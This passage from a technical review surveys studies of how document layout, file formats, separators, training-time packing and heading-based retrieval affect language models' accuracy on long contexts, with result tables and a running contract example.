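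With the marks removed, Haiku may have mixed up which lines belonged to which entry. A model that is off by a few lines will give the right kind of fact about a different solar system. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Sonnet did so well with the same lines in a much longer context.

### When a layout changes the refusals

Part of Sonnet's result at 512,000 tokens comes from refusals. With headed sections, it failed to answer 20 of 60 questions correctly, and in about 15 of those cases it replied that it had insufficient information. It got 40 of the other 45 or so right (about 89%), close to its overall score with plain lines. So plain lines may have made Sonnet more likely to answer without making it much better at finding facts. But a model can also refuse because it failed to find the fact, and either way the user gets no answer.

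Refusals were even more common when a question contained a mistake. One question asked whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the context gave its width as 412 thousand. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku refused 90% of such questions across the four layouts, even though it answered most direct questions correctly in three of those layouts. Someone who asks whether the Orrin Glass contract ends in March might therefore get a refusal, when they would have got the end date by asking for it directly.

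### File formats and tables

In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had eleven models write database queries after looking up the database's structure in files, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between four file formats. Accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. YAML and JSON are common formats for storing names and values, and TOON is a newer, more compact one. The choice of model mattered far more than the format, as the strongest group of models scored 21 points higher than the open models.

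Some individual models were more sensitive to format. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON, while the three strongest models varied by only 2 to 5 points. With 100 questions and one run of each, differences of 5 points could easily be chance. The models also searched the files and read only what the search returned, so the study is better evidence about agents that look things up than about models that read a full context.

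File format also influenced how models read ambiguous questions. A customer's "state" could mean the state in their home address or the state where they made a purchase. Among the models, 72% chose one of these readings when given Markdown files, but only 33% did when given YAML files. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model in the study, chose the correct reading in every format.

A compact format didn't always save tokens. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but models used 38% more tokens with them on average. One reason is that models kept searching for patterns from familiar formats instead of TOON's keywords. In the worst case, Haiku needed 16 searches with TOON for a question that took 3 with YAML.

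Studies of tables also show modest differences that depend on the model:

- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared tables in Markdown with tables in HTML, the notation of web pages. GPT models did as well or better with HTML, while results for Claude models were mixed.
- *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found that Markdown took 8 to 17% fewer tokens than HTML with similar accuracy. However, Markdown flattens merged cells and headers with several levels, so for complicated tables the content doesn't stay quite the same.
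- *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found lower accuracy with LaTeX, a typesetting notation, but the ranking of the formats changed with the set of tables.

Familiarity with the format may explain much of this. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a system trained to answer questions about tables. The system's accuracy dropped when the tables were in a format it hadn't seen in training, and largely recovered when the researchers trained it on that format. Accuracy then differed little between Markdown and plain comma-separated values. If this holds for other models, the best format for a folder is probably a common one, and converting between common formats is unlikely to help much.

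### Large effects in small models

The effects are much larger in experiments with small, older models. In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of long random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Replacing the hyphens inside the identifiers with ampersands reduced LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 81.0% to 10.2%.

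Changing the separators in identifiers is closer to changing their spelling than their layout, because the model has to match and copy the altered strings. The number of tokens may partly explain the differences in accuracy. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy tended to be lower with separators that split the identifiers into more tokens (a correlation of −0.82). But LLaMA-2's accuracy also varied, even though many of these separators give it the same number of tokens.

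The researchers then built a method that picks a format for ordinary documents. It replaces the spaces in half of the sentences with a character such as a hyphen or a colon, and chooses the character that gives the most balanced attention:

`balance = 1 − 2·|μ − 0.5|`

Here μ is the average position of the model's attention, from 0 at the start of the context to 1 at the end. The measure is flawed because attention split equally between the first and last tokens gives a μ of 0.5 and a perfect balance of 1, even though everything in between gets no attention.

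The method improved LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by nearly 30% when one of ten passages contained the answer. On LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, it added only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Scores there were mostly around the 25% expected from guessing, so the result doesn't support adding hyphens to long documents such as contracts.

Gupte, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?*, used descriptions of variables from car software at General Motors. They wrote each description either as a list of names and values or as a paragraph, and put an ID above it. The models had to give a fact about one variable, such as its data type, and the ID of the document that contained it. These are the percentages of correct answers with about 4,000 tokens of context:

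| Model | Fact, list | Fact, paragraph | Document ID, list | Document ID, paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 79 | 24 | 28 |
| Vicuna-7B | 53 | 72 | 35 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 76 | 96 | 99 |

Paragraphs helped the two older models with both tasks but made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at giving the fact. Gupte and colleagues attribute the differences to the format, but the prompts and contexts also differed in other ways. The list prompt named a variable and the field to return, while the paragraph prompt asked an ordinary question. The contexts held 25 lists but only 22 paragraphs. With just ten questions, one awkward question could also shift a score noticeably.

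### Knowing where a fact is and knowing what it says

The same experiment shows that a model can give the right fact but fail to identify its source. With lists, Vicuna gave the right fact 53% of the time but the right document only 35% of the time. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a fact counted if it appeared anywhere in the reply, while a document ID generally counted only if it was the first one given.

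But the scoring can't explain why the gap grew as the context got longer. When Gupte and colleagues increased the context from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score for facts in lists fell only from 98% to 97%, while its score for document IDs fell from 96% to 84%. FILM-7B, which was specially trained on long contexts, fell from 88% to 80% on facts and from 83% to 52% on IDs.

One likely reason is that naming the document takes an extra step. A model can use the words of the question to find the fact, but nothing in the question resembles the ID, so the model must then work out which of many similar IDs stands above that fact. This would also fit the gain in *LOFT* from repeating each passage's number after its text.

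A model asked for the Orrin Glass date and its source could therefore give the correct date but cite the wrong document. Sourati and colleagues found the opposite error in Gemini models, which cited the right page but gave the wrong value. Checking that the cited document exists, or even that it is the right contract, doesn't confirm the date.

### Structure in documents and in instructions

In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) argue that markup helps a model read documents but hurts when the model has to write from it. Their evidence comes from a system that drafts tenders, which are formal bids for contracts, by reading the buyer's forms and writing the answers.

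The share of reviewers' comments matched to the right question rose from 61% to 97.8% after the researchers started giving the model documents with nested tags that show which text belongs to which table cell. But they also changed the matching method, which could account for the whole gain. The old version used ordinary software that linked a comment to a question only if the comment was attached to exactly the right piece of text, while the new version asked a model to judge which question the comment was about.

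The spreadsheet results have a similar problem. On three runs with the same file, the old version found 404, 280 and 340 cells that needed an answer, and the new one found 310 each time. Besides using markup, the new version judged each sheet separately, checked that judgement with a second call to the model and combined the results of two methods. Markup may have helped in both tasks, but the comparisons don't show how much.

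The test of instructions was cleaner. For each bid, the system gets notes about what to emphasize, which partners to name and what prices to use. The test compared notes in prose with the same notes in nested XML, where tags such as "partners" and "pricing" sit inside a larger "bid" tag. A model judged 23 of 31 answers good when the notes were in prose, and 15 of 31 when they were in XML.

Answers were judged good if they answered the question instead of restating it. With XML, more than twice as many of the bad answers opened with a sentence about what the buyer required. The buyer's tag came near the top of the notes, and the researchers think this made the buyer the most obvious subject for a first sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the facts in the answers were right. It also comes from a single tender, and the judge model was from the same family as the model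 that wrote the answers. The researchers call the difference suggestive.

Other evidence suggests that the harm depends on the model. In a separate experiment, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, in the same four layouts as VeyraBench. With 40 rules, four of the models followed about the same share in every layout, but the share Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 18 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines. Some of its replies contained only what looked like a fragment of its own checking, with no essay.

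None of this contradicts Anthropic's advice to wrap each document in tags. Those tags mark where source material begins and ends, whereas the tender notes were instructions on what to write.

### What a heading does for a model

A heading consists of words on their own line and symbols that mark them as a heading. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) separated the two in experiments on five models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. Deleting a heading made the prose after it harder for the models to predict, but changing only its notation had no measurable effect.

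This suggests that the benefit comes from a short line such as "Termination" above a clause, whether or not it has hash signs in front of it. Haiku's trouble with plain lines conflicts with this, because Eliav removed the marks but kept the line breaks. But unlike Eliav, Freeburg measured how well models predicted the next words, and a heading can help with that without making a fact easier to find.

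Models have also seen very different amounts of markup in training. C4, an older collection of web text, kept only lines that ended in punctuation, which removed most headings. Llama 3's developers removed Markdown markers because they found that these lowered performance. Newer collections include many PDFs converted to text with their headings marked. Freeburg split several collections into passages of equal length and found no structural markers in 89% of the passages from C4, compared with 15% of those from one recent PDF collection. If familiarity matters, this could be one reason different models perform best with different layouts.

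### Separators in training

Developers join many documents into one long training sequence, a practice called packing, to use their hardware efficiently. A model could then mistake the end of one document for background to the next, as it could when reading a folder of unrelated files.

In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) tested whether separators help by training Llama-3.1-8B to accept a million tokens, once with a special marker between documents and once without. Without the marker, the model scored 1.0 point lower on RULER at lengths up to a million tokens, and 3.5 points lower (22.8 instead of 26.3) on InfiniteBench, which mixes artificial and realistic tasks. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the RULER score changed by only 0.2 points. These effects are small, and another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

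Developers can also block attention between documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, in which each document ends with a marker and a token can attend only to its own document. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) tested blocking attention and adding markers on a diffusion model, which fills in text at many positions at once instead of writing it in order. Either one greatly reduced interference between documents, compared with joining them and doing neither.

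The models in these studies had a whole training run to learn what the marker meant, so these results don't show that putting a row of dashes between files will help a model that has already been trained.

### Packing related documents together

Separators matter less than the documents they separate. When the documents in a training sequence are unrelated, the earlier ones are of almost no use for predicting the current one, so the model gets little practice at using distant text. Staniszewski, Tworkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization*, tried to make earlier text more useful by grouping related documents. Their method starts with a random document, adds the most similar one in the collection, then adds the one most similar to that, and continues until the sequence is full.

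They used this method to train models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of 32,000 tokens. On the needle test, a model trained this way found the needle at every depth, while one trained on randomly packed documents found it only near the end of the context. Packing related documents together also raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points when models learned to classify questions from hundreds of examples in the context. Much of the related material was code, so the skill seems to carry over to other kinds of text.

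To check that similarity was the cause, Staniszewski and colleagues replaced some of the similar documents with random ones while training a much smaller model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.10 with similar documents, 3.16 when half of the choices were random and 3.22 when 90% were, almost the same as the 3.23 for ordinary random packing. Blocking attention between documents would presumably remove this benefit, because the model could no longer use the similar documents.

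Packing too many documents into one training sequence may do harm. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models on Wikipedia articles and then asked questions that required facts from several of them. Llama 3.2 3B answered 57% correctly after training on one article per sequence, 68% with six and 63% with ten. It also made more mistakes about what the articles said with ten than with one. Packing helped only when the model could attend from one article to another. The models answered from memory, so the best number of articles for learning facts may not be the best for learning to find them in a context.

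## Using document structure to choose what the model reads

A search program or another model can first use a document's headings to pick the sections worth reading, so the main model gets a few passages instead of the whole folder.

Shortening the input can help a model regardless of which text is removed, and an ordinary search that ignores headings also shortens it. Structure therefore deserves credit only if it leads to better text than an ordinary search would find at the same length. Few studies make that comparison, and those that do find much smaller gains than the headline results suggest.

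### From outline to answer

*Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a document's outline to choose passages. Suppose someone asks when the Orrin Glass contract ends. An ordinary search returns five passages, one of them from the section on deliveries. A model called the router then gets the contract's outline, which shows every heading but only the text around that passage. The router can keep a passage, open a heading or stop. It opens "Term and termination", and the text of that section replaces the text on deliveries. The router keeps the clause that gives the end date, 30 June 2027, and stops. The reader then answers from the passages the router kept.

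The router was a small Llama model. It learned from about 24,000 examples that a larger model had made using only the questions, without their answers. To see which parts mattered, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several right answers:

| Version | Right answers in the passages (%) | Passage length (words) | Right answers in the reply (%) |
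| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 57.3 | 104 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary search, no router | 51.7 | 100 | 40.9 |
| Router without the outline | 49.8 | 68 | 41.3 |
| Router that cannot open headings | 52.9 | 82 | 42.5 |
| Router that cannot refuse | 61.2 | 176 | 42.9 |

The full method beat ordinary search by 4.4 points with passages of almost the same length, so a shorter input doesn't seem to explain the gain. The lengths are probably averages per passage, since the search returned five passages, so the totals could differ if the router rejected whole documents. Adding a router without an outline gained only 0.4 points, so the extra model alone doesn't explain the gain either. Much of the benefit came from letting the router open headings to reach text that the search had missed. Even when the router started with only headings and no text, the reply score was 43.7%.

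In the last row, the router had to keep or open something at every step. It collected more of the right answers, but the extra text led the reader to give fewer of them.

### Why headings need a placebo

Most search systems divide documents into pieces and convert each piece to an embedding. Adding a heading to a piece changes its embedding, but so would adding any other words. If search then improves, the heading may have supplied useful information, or the change may have helped by accident. Cutting documents at section boundaries also changes the length of the pieces, so an improvement could come from the boundaries or from the new lengths.

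Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, controlled for both. They kept the average length of the pieces nearly equal, at about 255 and 260 tokens on one collection. They also used a placebo based on heading paths, which list the document's title and the headings above a piece, such as "Orrin Glass supply contract > Term and termination". In the placebo, each piece got a heading path with the same number of levels from a different document.

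They tested four ways in which structure might help a search:

- cutting documents at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length
- adding a short description, written by a language model, of where each piece fits in its document
- adding the piece's heading path
- choosing sections first, then searching only within them

One collection had 200 long Wikipedia articles and 951 questions written by a language model. The other had 1,585 papers on language processing and 4,303 questions from human readers. For most of the tests, software removed the original headings, then a language model divided the documents into sections and wrote new headings.

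The score rewards a search for placing the evidence near the top of its results:

`score = Σ gain_i / log2(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order`

Here `gain_i` is the fraction of the evidence that result i covers and higher-ranked results don't. Suppose one piece contains 60% of the evidence and another contains the other 40%. If they rank first and third, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. The best order puts them first and second, which gives 0.85, so the score is 0.80/0.85 = 0.94.

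These are the scores for the top ten results, multiplied by 100. Four of them were calculated from differences that the paper reports, so they could be off by 0.1.

| Version | Wikipedia | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-length pieces | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| Fixed-length pieces with descriptions | 39.1 | 11.4 |
| Pieces cut at section boundaries | 40.3 | 11.7 |
| The same pieces with another document's heading path | 40.3 | 10.9 |
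| The same pieces with their own heading path | 41.3 | 12.5 |
| Own heading path, choosing sections first | 38.0 | 11.0 |

Cutting at section boundaries and adding real heading paths both helped. Real paths beat the placebo by 1.0 point on Wikipedia and 1.6 on the papers, both statistically significant differences. So the words in the headings matter, not just the added text. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first level of the path.

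On the papers, however, the placebo did worse than no path at all, perhaps because another paper's title made pieces match the wrong questions. Comparing real paths with no path is therefore a better way to measure how much headings help, and real paths gained only about 1 point on each collection.

The choice of where to cut the documents produced the largest gain, 4.1 points on Wikipedia and 1.9 on the papers. But this was not one of the four comparisons that Kuehlkamp and colleagues registered in advance, and they give no confidence interval for it, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the comparison with the placebo.

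Adding written descriptions to fixed-length pieces helped, but less than dividing the text in better places did. The descriptions also took up space, so when the search could return only 512 tokens, including the descriptions, it found less of the evidence with them than without them.

Choosing sections first lowered the score on both collections. The method ranked sections by the average embedding of their pieces, kept the best five and searched only those. At least one of the five sections contained evidence for 60 to 68% of questions on Wikipedia, but only 17 to 20% on the papers, which had about 22,000 sections. Re-ranking the results with a second model recovered most of the loss on the papers but little of it on Wikipedia. Choosing among a dozen headings in one contract should be much easier than choosing among thousands, but the study didn't test this.

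Authors' own headings scored 1.3 points higher than the model's on Wikipedia, with no clear difference on the papers, which is encouraging for anyone whose documents have no headings. However, Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured only the search, so their results don't show whether a reader would give better answers.

### Chapters first, then passages

Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, did measure answers. Their method matches the question against a short summary of each chapter and selects three to seven chapters. It then searches for passages within them and extends the best ones with neighbouring text, up to 1,500 tokens in all. They compared it with flat search, which ranks all the passages in a document without regard to chapters:

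| What the reader received | QuALITY, articles of about 5,000–7,000 tokens (%) | NovelQA, novels of over 200,000 tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 79.3 | – |
| Passages from flat search | 70.4 | 56.8 |
| Passages from selected chapters | 81.0 | 55.7 |

On QuALITY, selecting chapters clearly beat flat search (p = 0.0019) and did not differ significantly from giving the reader the full article. With only 179 questions, this doesn't establish that chapter selection is as good as the full article. Even the 9-point gap between flat search and the full article was only modestly significant (p = 0.029), so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

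The two searches tied on 1,526 questions from NovelQA. Selecting chapters did about 2 points better on questions about counting and meaning, but more than 8 points worse on questions about a story's setting. Singh and Weems suggest that a chapter summary is of little help in finding a fact stated in one passage. The differences between question types are tentative, because some types had few questions and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

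Oddly, the method helped on short articles but not on books, where chapters should help most. The short articles, from QuALITY, have no chapters, so software divided them into artificial ones. The gain on QuALITY therefore isn't evidence that authors' chapters are useful.

A simpler explanation is that the other method gave the reader more text. On QuALITY, flat search supplied five passages, while the other method supplied five plus their neighbours. On NovelQA, flat search supplied eight, and its disadvantage disappeared, though the change could have other causes. Singh and Weems also ran a fairer comparison on 113 questions about five books, with five passages from each method and no neighbouring text. The proportion of passages from the right chapter was 26.4% with flat search and 29.7% with the other method, but the number of questions with at least one passage from the right chapter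 rose only from 91 to 92.

### Comparisons at equal length

Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026), in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, used the same passages, reader and token limit for every search method. Their own method, NavTree, divides a document into halves, quarters and so on, then works down from the whole document to the passages that best match the question. They tested it on 2,086 QuALITY questions:

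| Limit on retrieved text (tokens) | Best flat search (%) | NavTree (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| 512 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| 1,024 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 77.0 | 76.7 |

The advantage of a hierarchy disappears when the texts are the same length, while each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about 5 points. A difference in length could plausibly explain a good part of Singh and Weems's 10.6-point gain on QuALITY, although they used a different reader.

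NavTree beat an older kind of tree that puts written summaries among the passages, by about 5 points at 2,000 tokens. Further tests by Jayraj and colleagues suggest this was because the summaries took up room that original passages could have used, although the paper presents the gain as a benefit of navigation. On questions that need several facts, NavTree beat keyword search on one set but was no better than the best flat search. Because NavTree splits documents by position, these results provide little evidence on whether headings help.

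*Beyond Chunking* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of a different kind of structure. Its method builds a tree from the relations between sentences, such as contrast or elaboration. The paper compares this with a tree made by repeatedly dividing the sentences in half, keeping everything else the same, including the search and the length of the retrieved text (200, 300 or 400 words).

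The tree based on meaning did better in all 36 combinations of reader, embedding model, length and test on QASPER and QuALITY, by 0.9 points on average and 2.1 at most. Because these comparisons reuse the same questions, they are weaker evidence than 36 independent wins would be, but they are still decent evidence that structure itself helps slightly.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.8 on QASPER when given the full paper (about 4,170 words) and 50.7 when given only the evidence that people had marked (about 129 words). Perfect selection therefore added 1.9 points. When Chen and colleagues gave the model the full paper plus the passages their method had found, set off by markers, the score rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points, even though the input was slightly longer. At least in this test, pointing out the evidence gave much of the benefit of selection without removing any text. The study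 doesn't show whether the markers or the repetition helped.

In *Three Sides of Retrieval*, Chong (2026) also found a gain from a longer input. The system tested matches the question to headings and adds the full pages under them, about three per question, to the passages from an ordinary search. The added pages slightly but significantly improved answers to questions about workplace documents (p = 0.031). Adding passages from the same section as those already found made no significant difference, so the gain may not come just from having more text. But the study used only eight documents, and a model judged each answer against a reference that the system had written with all its features on. This favours any feature that helped write the references.

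### The right section, but too little of it

A search can find the right section and still leave out the answer. *CHRONODOSSIER* (Sturgill and Choi, 2026) tested this with invented life histories of 1,000 to 10,000 words, divided into sections labelled by topic and period. The search selected three sections for each question but gave the model at most 550 characters of each.

In longer histories the sections were longer too, so the excerpts covered less of them. The share of a correctly chosen section that appeared in the excerpt fell from about 83% in the shortest histories to 8% in the longest. Accuracy fell with it:

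| Reader | Input | 1,000 words (%) | 10,000 words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Full history | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Excerpts | 96.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Excerpts | 98.5 | 64.4 |

The search was rarely at fault. Of the 188 questions with a known right section, it found a correct section for 178 with GPT-5.1 and 183 with Claude. To check whether the excerpts were the problem, Sturgill and Choi gave the readers each chosen section in full. This fixed 29 of 32 GPT-5.1 failures and 25 of 30 Claude failures in which the excerpt had left out the answer. When the excerpt had included the answer, full sections fixed only 2 of 8 failures for GPT-5.1 and 1 of 8 for Claude.

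The histories of different lengths described different people and came with different questions, so the table can't show the effect of length alone. The test with whole sections is stronger evidence, because it used the same people and questions.

Choosing more sections didn't help when the total amount of text stayed the same. Choosing 12 sections instead of 3 raised the share of the right sections found from 64% to 97%, but halved the amount of text included from those sections. Out of 520 answers, GPT-5.1 got 5 fewer correct, Claude got 12 fewer and Gemma got 2 more.

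Software can pick the right section by its heading but cut the text too short. In the Orrin Glass contract, for example, an excerpt from "Term and termination" might give the notice period but stop just before the end date, so the model would miss that date.

### Where outlines fall short

How much an outline helps depends on the accuracy of its headings. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) compared headings extracted by software with the true ones. True headings improved results by 3 to 6% on average, and by 2 to 12% on contracts, where the software identified headings less accurately. The average loss from using extracted headings was moderate because the text under a missed heading usually ended up in the section before it.

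The outline also takes up space in the context of the model that uses it. *VistaTree* (2026) notes that the full outline of a document longer than a thousand pages, such as a clinical trial report, may not fit. The model can instead open the outline one level at a time, but then it cannot compare all the sections at once.

Some questions can't be answered from a single section. In *AdaNav* (2026), using an outline for every question gave 61.4% accuracy on a test with long documents. Accuracy rose to 65.7% when the system scanned every page for general questions and went directly to specific items, such as a particular table. A request for every contract that ends in 2027 is a general question, and no single heading in the folder will lead to all of them.
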